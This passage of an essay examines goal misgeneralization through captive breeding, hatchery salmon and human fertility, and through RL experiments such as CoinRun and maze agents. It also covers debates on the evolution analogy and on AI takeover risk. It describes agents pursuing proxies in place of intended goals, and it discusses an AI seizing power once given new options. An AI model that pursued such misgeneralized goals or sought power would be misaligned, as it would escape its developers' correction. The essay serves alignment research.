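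*Captive carnivores not up to wild living* (2008) reports that most of the deaths were related to human activities. Owen's *Most Captive-Born Predators Die If Released* (2008) quotes an interview in which Jule blamed a lack of hunting skills and a lack of fear of people. A wolf that cannot catch prey has the right goal but lacks the skill to achieve it, which is a capability failure. A lack of fear is harder to classify. A wolf that wanders near people because it has never learned that they are dangerous lacks knowledge, while one that seeks people out because they used to feed it is following a proxy for food. The survival figures do not separate these two cases.

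Keepers can sometimes teach captive-bred animals the habits they lack. The first whooping cranes released in Florida tended to sleep on dry ground and use dense vegetation, where bobcats killed them. Only 36% of the first year's birds and 32% of the second year's survived for a year. The breeding centres then put standing water in the pens to encourage the birds to roost in water, as wild cranes do, and mowed the plants to get them used to open ground. Of the third year's birds, 47% survived for a year. The project also cleared cover around the release sites, so the birds' new habits may not explain all of the improvement.

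More recent evidence on releases is mixed. *The endangered brain* (2023) quotes an old comparison in which 13% of reintroductions from captive sources succeeded, compared with 31% from wild sources, and a newer one in which both succeeded about 88% of the time. These are rates for whole projects, and definitions of success vary widely, so they can't be compared directly with the carnivores' individual survival. According to Conservation Evidence, which summarises studies of conservation methods, a controlled study in Italy found that captive-born chamois, a kind of mountain goat-antelope, reproduced in similar numbers to wild-caught ones after release. But *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard (Chlamydotis macqueenii)* (2026) describes high mortality after release as a major limitation, and links it to predators, difficulties with migration and poor adaptation to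 natural surroundings.

### Hatchery fish and new selection

Hatcheries release nearly 5.5 billion young Pacific salmon each year. Hatchery fish can change genetically within a generation, because a trait that helps a young fish in a crowded tank may not help it in a river. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning* (2023) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Domestication selection favours traits in captivity that may be a disadvantage in the wild. Relaxed selection occurs when traits needed in the wild no longer matter in captivity, so nothing maintains them.

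Steelhead, the sea-going form of the rainbow trout, are the best-studied example. In Oregon's Hood River, Araki and colleagues compared natural-origin fish with first-generation hatchery fish, whose parents had grown up in the wild. Christie and colleagues later made the same comparison inside the hatchery. *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (Christie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The table shows lifetime reproductive success, with natural-origin fish set at 100 in each environment.

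| | Breeding in the river | Breeding in the hatchery |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-origin fish | 100 | 100 |
| First-generation hatchery fish | 85 | Nearly 200 |

Hatchery fish did worse than wild fish in the river but much better in the hatchery, so they were not simply weaker. *Genetic adaptation to novel environments can occur on ecological timescales* (Christie, Marine and colleagues, 2012) used a multigenerational family tree and concluded that domestication selection could explain the decline in the wild. The loss may be larger in other populations. An early review of salmon found that hatchery fish from the first few generations averaged half the reproductive success of natural-origin fish when both spawned in the wild, and attributed at least part of the difference to genetic adaptation to captivity.

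The 2026 experiment tested whether such differences are heritable. The researchers caught adult steelhead returning to another Oregon river, some of natural origin and some from a hatchery, where they had spent only their first year. From 15 sets of parents, they bred offspring with two hatchery parents, two natural-origin parents or one of each, and raised them all under identical conditions. In the young fish, 385 genes differed in activity between those with two hatchery parents and those with two natural-origin parents.

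If the hatchery had merely affected the mothers' condition, offspring of hatchery mothers and natural-origin fathers should have differed from offspring of natural-origin mothers and hatchery fathers. Only five genes differed between the two groups. The remaining explanations are natural selection in the hatchery and inherited chemical marks that change gene activity without changing the DNA itself.

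*Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* (2021) links inherited changes to survival by showing that the offspring of hatchery fish grew faster in the hatchery than the offspring of wild fish, but survived less well under wild conditions. The study found no clear tendency for the fastest-growing families to survive worst, so a direct trade-off between growth and survival is still unproven.

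None of this shows that a hatchery fish pursues the wrong goal. Many of the affected genes are involved in growth, immunity and metabolism, and a fish that dies of an infection may have behaved correctly. Sometimes the problem is a lack of skill. *Effects of domestication and captive breeding on reaction to moving objects* (2023) reports that captive-bred masu salmon are poor at avoiding moving objects, and links this to a decline in their sense organs.

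### How much of the parallel with AI survives?

Someone who counted every failed breeding programme as a goal failure would badly overestimate how often goals fail. People could make the same mistake with AI.

Several of these causes have rough counterparts in language models, though a rhino's hormones have no obvious one. The panda that mates only with a partner it likes resembles a model that can do a task but needs a better prompt, and Shah and colleagues would still count such a model as capable. A zoo-born wolf that cannot hunt resembles a model that never trained on the task. Hatchery fish resemble a model that has had further training, which can't be used to test the effect of the environment alone because its weights have changed too.

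Sexual imprinting still counts as a goal failure. Tex courted competently but pursued the wrong target, and she had not become more intelligent. An alignment researcher who wants a counterexample to the idea that goals fail only when intelligence rises can use the imprinted birds, but should leave out the pandas and rhinos.

How closely a hand-reared crane that prefers people resembles a trained AI depends on whether we compare the AI's training to evolution or to the chick's own learning. Evolution gave cranes a rule that amounts to preferring the kind of animal that reared them. The rule worked as long as cranes reared cranes, and it did not change when people took over. If evolution is the learning process, hand-rearing is a shift after learning, like moving the coin in CoinRun after training. But the chick learned about people in the new environment, so for the chick the shift happened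 during learning. The closest AI counterpart to the chick is a model that acquires the wrong target from its training data, rather than a trained model that meets an unfamiliar situation.

Imprinting is also a specialised way of learning, in which an animal learns a few things during a brief period, such as whom to follow and whom to court. A neural network has no evolved rule that makes it copy its carer, and later training can still change what it pursues. Developers therefore can't use the cranes to estimate how likely an AI is to learn a wrong target, or how firmly it would hold on to one.

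## Did humans depart from reproduction because they grew smarter or because their world changed?

Humans are the example alignment writers use most often. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people now use contraception, and many eat more sweet food than is good for them. Soares and Yudkowsky both cite this as a warning about AI. The example combines two possible causes, because collective knowledge has grown enormously and people have used it to transform their surroundings. Individual brains have changed little over the same period.

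UN figures reported in *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026) show that the average has since fallen to about 2.2. Sixty years is only two or three generations, which is too short for natural selection to change the human brain much, so the decline must mainly have come from changes in people's surroundings or in what they learned from them.

### Fewer births, more people

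In countries with low mortality, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. According to IFFS Lens, an atlas built on UN data, 130 of 237 countries and areas were below that level in 2023. Births worldwide peaked at 146.1 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132.1 million by 2023.

The UN expects world fertility to fall below replacement around 2050, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this probably happened in 2026, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). They also find that the decline now extends to poorer and less educated people, who used to have larger families.

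Total population gives the opposite impression because it is still rising, in part because many of today's adults were born when families were larger. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports the UN's projection of 8.30 billion people in July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year, or about 69 million people. The UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect 9 billion in 2056.

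Births per woman also exaggerate the contrast with the distant past, when many children died young. Human numbers barely grew for most of prehistory, so on average only about two of each woman's children survived to adulthood. By that measure, people today reproduce about as successfully as their remote ancestors did. Unlike their ancestors, though, they have food and medicine that would let them raise many more children, and most choose not to.

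### The same brains with more knowledge

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture caused the leap in human abilities. What most animals learn is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they have learned.

Pope roughly estimates how much this matters. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the shared culture, culture gains the equivalent of more than 100,000 updates while evolution makes one. The inputs are guesses, but the gap is large enough that they could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Pope adds that evolution made very few changes to the brain's architecture while culture was accumulating. If he is right, much of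 what looks like growing intelligence is knowledge that each new person gets from the world around them.

Enjoying sweet food requires less understanding than using contraception. A taste for sweetness once led our ancestors to ripe fruit and other sources of energy. Someone who enjoys ice cream needs no more intelligence than those ancestors had, and doesn't need to know how to make it. The ice cream triggers an old preference, much as the beer bottle did for the jewel beetle. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, triggers the same preference while providing almost no energy.

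Contraception requires more understanding. People who use it usually know that sex can lead to pregnancy and want to prevent that, so they are not mistaking one thing for another as the beetle did. But this understanding is old. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, notes that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. Modern contraceptives are more reliable and easier to obtain, which is a change in the user's environment.

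### Is a modern person a new training run?

Pope also objects to comparing modern people with an AI that misbehaves after training. In CoinRun, researchers trained an agent and then moved the coin, but no human learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern city. Each person learns from birth, from rewards and prediction errors. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same system on different data, so the change in environment affects people while they are learning.

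Ice cream illustrates the objection. A person who eats it finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again. Reward is expected to have this effect, so nothing has misgeneralized at the level of the individual. Pope concludes that human history gives no reason to expect extreme differences between an AI's behaviour in training and its behaviour in use. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* points out that he doesn't claim the human case as evidence for his own side either. Pope's post won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

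One reply is that humans are the product of two learning processes. Over many lifetimes, natural selection shapes genes, including those that make some things feel rewarding. The brain then learns within a single lifetime. On this view, evolution corresponds to a language model's long training, and a human life corresponds to a conversation, where the model adapts to the text in it. The match is loose, because experience rewires a brain, while a conversation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged.

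Another reply is that the brain's rewards do encourage eating ice cream, and that those rewards are the problem. Humans evolved a reward for sweetness that worked well enough until sweet things stopped being nourishing. Developers could make a similar mistake by choosing a reward because it is easy to calculate. Pope answers that developers can choose an AI's training data and correct a reward that turns out badly, whereas evolution can do neither during a person's life.

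As with the hand-reared cranes, the timing of the shift depends on which learning process we consider. A person's inborn rewards are in place before they meet the modern world, so the shift comes after those rewards are learned. The habits and ambitions they build on those rewards form in the modern world. Neither case requires the person to be more intelligent than an ancestor. Two equally intelligent people can come to want different things because they grew up in different surroundings.

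### Has anything failed?

Kaj Sotala questions the premise that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness. He regards fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the target of selection. He imagines breeding peppered moths for paleness, using a single gene with a pale version and a dark version.

| Moths | Number | Share allowed to breed | Number that breed |
|---|---|---|---|
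| Two pale copies | 36 | 100% | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 50% | 8 |

The moths start with 120 pale copies of the gene (2 × 36 + 48) and 80 dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The pale version has a fitness of 45 (5,400 divided by 120) and the dark version 32.5. Sotala says it would be strange to describe the breeder as selecting for fitness. The breeder selected for paleness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading, arguing that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions.

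On this view, selection gave humans many desires, including a wish for children. Sotala points out that a desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants, because a baby soon dies if nobody wants to look after it. Most people still want children; in a 2022 study he cites, 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted any. He also notes that foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are an asset. Small modern families might then be an old, flexible response to circumstances rather than a goal failure.

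A critic replied that what selection favours does not change at random. Whether pale or dark moths spread depends on which colour helps them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are a better description of what selection favours than any particular colour. Another critic pointed to sperm banks, where a man could father hundreds of children with little effort. Hardly any men try, although they could easily work out that it would spread their genes. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured using them. That may defend his point about selection, but it also explains how people with unchanged desires miss a new opportunity to reproduce.

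Sotala accepts a weaker version of the evolutionary argument, in which a drive keeps producing the same behaviour even when the behaviour's consequences have changed. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. He thinks the persistence of parental care is, if anything, weak evidence that good goals can survive a large rise in capability.

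Cannell goes further and calls human evolution a success for alignment. He estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out. He admits that we wouldn't be here to ask if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing.

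The main objection to Cannell is that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene can do this while making life harder for everyone as it spreads. In an invented example, non-carriers have 1.2 − 0.5p surviving offspring each, where p is the share of the population that carries the gene, and carriers always have 0.1 more. The first carriers have 1.3 each. Once everyone carries the gene, each has 0.8, and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation. Selection favours the gene throughout its spread, so a large population is not a reliable sign of what selection favoured.

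Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans succeed by any reasonable measure. His critics answered that selection within a species is far stronger, and that he had picked an extreme outcome and afterwards declared it the goal.

A 2026 post titled "The evolution argument sucks" also considers humans at least partly aligned with spreading their genes, since most want a future with people like themselves in it. Its main argument is that a genome can't reliably specify a brain that will grow up wanting something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever its surroundings. Evolution's failure to produce such a brain is therefore weak evidence about training, which adjusts the artificial brain directly. The post grants only that a selection process can produce a mind with goals other than the criterion it selected for. It argues that researchers now have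 direct evidence of how AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, which should outweigh any analogy.

Much of this disagreement comes from using different standards of success.

| Standard | How people today measure up |
|---|---|
| Total number of humans | Very well, with 8.3 billion people and further growth expected |
| Share of genes in the next generation | Far below what most people could achieve if they tried |
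| Having and caring for children | Most people still have children or want them |
| Using sweetness to find nourishing food | Badly, where sweet food is cheap and has little other value |

Cofnas's definition of mismatch applies to single traits, so using it doesn't require deciding what the whole person evolved to do. By that definition, the taste for sweetness is the clearest failure of the four. The desire for sex still often leads to children, but much less reliably because of contraception.

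### What developers can do that evolution could not

The argument resumed in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution did not select creatures for pursuing genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers try to make systems that behave well in them. Developers can also test an AI in many settings, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape an individual mind in detail, while evolution selects among randomly varied genomes. They have limited tools for looking inside the mind. And they can train against a desire to gain power or make copies of itself, while evolution strongly favored such desires.

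Jeremy Gillen answered that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. Gillen reads the comparison with evolution as support for only one premise, that the link between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book's further premises are that some of these complications are hard to spot or patch, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built new AIs. Gillen notes that the chapter only briefly supports the claim that some complications are hard to spot, and does not support the claim that some are hard to patch.

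Gillen also argued that the differences MacAskill pointed out concern the whole process of developing an AI, in which people inspect the results and make changes, whereas the comparison is with a single training run. A defender of MacAskill replied that the book doesn't draw this distinction carefully and that few readers would notice it. The defender has a point, because if developers can catch and correct a bad goal between runs, the book's conclusion is weaker, regardless of how the first premise is worded. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high.

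Human evolution supports the premise about training environments and preferences in Gillen's reconstruction of the argument, and that premise could be true of a system that never gets smarter. The premises about reflection and building new AIs concern greater capability, and they need evidence other than human evolution.

Some defenders think the human case is valuable because people gained so many new options. Hunter-gatherers had few options and could do little to alter their surroundings, while modern people have many and can alter a great deal. An AI would go through a similar change if it went from answering questions to being able to seize power. New options let a creature satisfy its preferences without the old side effects. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, the pessimistic character gives the example of parental love, saying that people in industrial societies have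 more ways to help those they love without spreading their genes.

These defenders argue that developers can't rehearse such a change. Giving the AI a little more power at a time might not show how it would act with much more, just as a general who is loyal with one battalion might still rebel with an army. If developers tried to fool the AI into thinking it could take over, it probably wouldn't believe them.

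This shows that a full rehearsal may be impossible, but smaller tests may still be useful. The argument applies whether an AI gains new options by becoming more intelligent or through a change in its surroundings, such as its developers connecting it to a bank account or a laboratory.

### Breeding as a rival comparison

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers to compare it to animal breeding. If people were bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely keep both traits throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept managing the breeding programme carefully, he finds it plausible that it would fail only once people's abilities far exceeded those of humans today.

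Dogs give this view some support. Compared with wolves, they have lower levels of a stress hormone and a stronger hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The optimist in Davis's dialogue expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would still be roughly loyal when they began to overtake us. Nobody has tried this, so we don't know whether the friendliness that breeders can produce would survive such a rise in intelligence.

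The pessimist in the dialogue answers with examples of breeding programmes that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects began eating larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. These failures are serious, but they differ from the CoinRun agent's. The breeders rewarded the wrong thing, and the hens did what was rewarded in the same environment where they had been selected.

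A defender of the book gives the example of tigers, which are bright orange. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so there was little selection pressure for any other colour. Humans can tell the difference, so a tiger that is hard for its prey to see is conspicuous to a human, even though the tiger itself hasn't changed. By analogy, developers control only the traits they measure, and an unmeasured trait may not matter until the situation changes.

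Breeding also has limits that AI training does not. A breeder can choose only which animals reproduce, and works mainly with traits the species already has. Davis's optimist points out that nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English, while developers can train a network on billions of examples of the responses they want. Such close supervision rules out many unwanted goals, provided that the examples cover the situations that matter. The comparison with breeding is therefore more favourable to developers than the one with natural selection.

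### Inventors and inheritors

Ngo is right that humans as a species created their own new environment, but very few individuals helped create it. Someone born today finds sugar refining and the contraceptive pill already in the world, as the beetle found the beer bottle. When someone with an ordinary human brain prefers sweets to more nourishing food, the preference fails at its old function even though that person's inborn ability has not increased. This is the clearest evidence in the human case against the idea that goals fail only when intelligence increases.

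The fall in fertility is weaker evidence. Modern people know far more than their ancestors did about planning their lives and preventing pregnancy, and that knowledge could reasonably count as greater capability. Small families are also less clearly a failure if Sotala is right about flexible family size. Knowing about nutrition, by contrast, probably helps people resist sweet food.

Intelligence did matter for the species as a whole, because no other animal could have built the modern world. Humans therefore created their own new environment, unlike mayflies, which encountered asphalt roads that humans had built.

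Human history is also a single case with no control group. No population with greater or lesser inborn ability entered the modern world under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether smarter creatures would have departed further from reproduction or would have noticed the change and corrected for it.

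## Do small trained agents pursue the wrong goal in new environments?

Researchers can test this question on small artificial agents, whereas nobody can rerun human history with different brains or a different world. They train an agent on one simple game, freeze its weights, change one feature of the game and watch what the agent does over many attempts. The agent has learned only that game and gains no new skills during the test, so if it pursues the wrong goal, an increase in intelligence can't be the cause.

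### Four tasks with one thing changed

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn reward. They adapted their tasks from Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. Most agents trained on 100,000 levels and were then tested on a changed version of the task that they hadn't seen in training. The rule for earning reward stayed the same.

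| Task | What earned reward | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often skipping the coin |
| Maze, first version | Reaching the cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
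| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

Every maze in the first maze task had a new layout, so the agent had to find a new route to the corner each time. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, which made the corner a less reliable guide. The larger the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

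In the second maze task, the training reward doesn't determine which object is right. A designer who wanted lines would call the agent's choice a goal failure, while one who wanted yellow objects would be satisfied. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an earlier version in which an agent had learned to fetch a yellow gem. When offered a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went for the star, so the agents in both versions chose by colour rather than shape.

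In the training levels for keys and chests, keys were scarce and each one could open a chest. In the test, half the keys were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward. The agent sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying, and spent the rest of the game on this instead of opening chests.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. A commenter on the 2021 post noted that goal failures fell by about two thirds, although breakdowns, in which the agent died or got stuck, became more common. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins placed randomly in the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

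### Had the agents lost their skills?

An agent that misses the coin may simply have lost its ability to play, so Langosco and colleagues counted a CoinRun run as a goal failure only if the agent missed the coin and still reached the end of the level. To reach the end, it had to jump over obstacles and dodge enemies in a layout it had never seen. If it died or got stuck, they counted a capability failure.

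Their formal test compares how well a goal and a fixed rule explain the agent's path, τ, without assuming which goal the agent has:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first formula averages over every goal R the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over every fixed rule d it might be following. The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand.

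The researchers tried this test in a grid world, on paths generated by rules they wrote, not by trained agents. The trial shows that the test works, but the evidence about CoinRun comes from counting how the runs ended.

Counts of collected coins are hard to interpret because an agent heading for the end of a level will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their own agent missed it less often. Two later tests suggest that any attraction to the coin was weak. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agents earned nearly the same reward as before. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%.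 Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead came from its skill at avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

The CoinRun agent less clearly meets Shah and colleagues' stricter condition, that it could still do the intended task. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent arguably couldn't fetch it. But the condition allows a little tuning, and Armstrong and colleagues offer some evidence that this is enough. They used their company's method to derive two possible goals from unlabelled pictures of the new levels, for a person to choose between. After 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent,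 the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for coins it had passed. The company was testing its own product, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

### What the agent's value estimates followed

The CoinRun agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses the next move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues collected these estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

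The researchers then altered the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although an agent acting on the critic's estimates would have stopped there or turned back. The two halves of the network had learned different proxies, so correcting the critic would not necessarily have corrected the agent's behaviour.

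Developers who had looked inside the agent before changing the levels might have been falsely reassured. jbkjr and Langosco describe how another team had earlier examined a CoinRun agent with the coin in its usual place. That agent seemed to value the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin elsewhere, the coin generally no longer contributed to the value estimate. The other team's published agent also ran past the coin. Jacob Hilton, a member of that team, pointed out that the changed levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, which may account for some of the contrast. But he had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

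### Leftover shields and a misleading partner

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the game. The agent moves around a grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earns one point, and a collision with a monster costs one. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. The researchers trained the agent on games of 25 moves and tested it on games of 200.

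Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 moves, so focusing on shields made sense. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-move games. Another agent, which had trained on 100-move games and so had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-move games.

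The agent caused this shift itself by destroying the monsters. Its weights were fixed, whereas the tree-chopping agent was still learning and grew more skilled as it cut down its forest. An agent can therefore create the conditions for its own goal failure using only the skills it already has.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a blog post, lists several goals that would have worked in the short games. The agent could collect shields and apples, collect shields only while monsters existed, or collect exactly five shields and then turn to apples. The post reports no experiments, but suggests that training tends to find the simplest goal that works because more settings of the network's weights will produce it. A commenter suspected that the order in which an agent learns things matters more.

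The agent that followed a misleading partner is a different kind of evidence, because Shah and colleagues did not design it to fail. Another team had built it to study learning by imitation. It was rewarded only for which spheres it visited, not for following its partner. During training, the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the order of the spheres.

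When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent did far worse than one moving at random. Its input included the rewards it had just received, so every penalty was a sign that the partner was wrong, yet it kept following. This weakens the argument that the agent still had the right goal but falsely believed its partner knew the correct order. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position as a side task, which may have made it attend to the partner more than the reward alone would have.

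### Training where the agent loses most

A mouse could pass its training by always running to the corner of the maze. To prevent this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training it mostly on the levels where it had the most to gain, measured by regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the mouse's own score. The table gives invented values for the mouse.

| Maze | Best possible score | Mouse's score | Regret |
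|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an opponent chooses the training mazes to maximize the mouse's regret. It will keep choosing mazes like the second until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. An opponent that only looked for low scores might choose the third, which can't teach the mouse anything. This kind of training is meant to achieve minimax regret, which means making the largest regret any opponent could cause as small as possible.

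Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the corner-running mouse can pass ordinary training if the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal is at most ε, the margin of error at which training stops. They also prove that if an opponent chooses the mix of levels and training stops within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent will score within ε of the best possible on any mix the opponent could have chosen. This guarantee requires an opponent that always finds the worst mix, and real software doesn't always find it.

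Researchers compared the methods in three small maze tasks: one where the cheese was usually in the corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10% of the underlying mix. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy in the corner task and in keys and chests until the share reached about 10%. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed kept their skills. They still scored well on ordinary levels and successfully pursued the proxy on the distinguishing ones.

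The regret-based methods stored levels and replayed those on which the agent's regret seemed highest. All of these methods worked in the corner task at a share of 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The best one also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked in all three tasks at every share above zero.

Exact calculations are seldom possible outside such simple games. When the same method estimated the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The estimates were unreliable because high scores were rare on levels with few chests. The method also needs distinguishing levels. If the training mix contained none, the program could help only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

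Within each task, the agents had the same network design and trained for the same number of steps, whether or not they later pursued the proxy. They differed in which levels they had practised on. These experiments resemble those that repaired an animal's surroundings, except that the researchers changed the surroundings in which the agent learned.

### How a training history shapes the goal

Many AI systems are trained in several stages with different targets. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how those stages combine. They trained agents to reach a target object in a maze, such as a red cross, using 12 possible targets in three colours and four shapes. They then trained some agents in a second stage with another target. This produced 108 agents with different training histories, and they trained a further 190 with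 a decoy object in the maze during at least one stage.

In the test, each agent entered mazes containing two objects, and the researchers recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no target had, which made 276 possible pairs. Every agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

Training did not require the agents to choose sensibly between unfamiliar objects, but their preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that an agent chose object A, with score a, over object B, with score b, with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Under this model, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

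Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with yellow objects. The proxy an agent learns may therefore depend on details of the network and the images, and results from one experiment don't reliably predict results from another.

Earlier training also affected the agents' later preferences. An agent trained to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker one for crosses, than an agent that had started with the red cross.

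Brown and Young explain both effects with a model in which each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the target's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version with invented numbers, all values start at zero, all features are equally easy to learn, and the fixed level is 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
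|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent already values red. Training needs to add only one more point, which it splits equally between red and cross. The agent would then prefer a blue diamond, worth 1, to a blue cross, worth 0.5, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching a cross.

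The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. It correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut comparisons, while a version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%. A version that used both stages but not their order reached 87%. Order therefore had a real but small effect overall, which gives only limited support to the blog commenter's suspicion.

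Most of these tests have no right answer, because only 23 of the 276 pairs include the object that a given agent was last trained to reach, and its training doesn't establish which object it should choose in the rest. The study is therefore better evidence that small agents carry stable preferences into new environments than that those preferences are wrong. It is also limited because Brown and Young used one type of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

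### Habits or goals?

A sceptic could say that these agents have habits, not goals. A habit ties one response to one kind of situation, while an agent with a goal can reach the same end by different means. The sceptic's best example is CoinRun, where the agent walked through the end wall and kept going. We would expect this from a habit of moving right, but not from a goal of reaching a particular place.

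The objection is weaker for the maze agents. An agent that reaches the corner in a new layout has to choose its moves based on the walls, because no fixed direction would get it there. The agent that followed its partner also had to cope with new obstacles. The consistent preferences that Brown and Young measured also fit the idea of a goal, but they don't prove it, because an agent drawn to some shapes more strongly than others would show the same consistency without any plan.

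*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes a middle position, in which an agent can have an internally represented goal without an explicit model of what is rewarding, as long as something it has learned plays a similar role. It isn't clear whether the CoinRun agent has learned anything like this. Jbkjr and Langosco avoid the question by using "goal" for whatever aim best describes the agent's behaviour. The definition of goal failure used for mayflies and beetles doesn't require an internally represented goal either.

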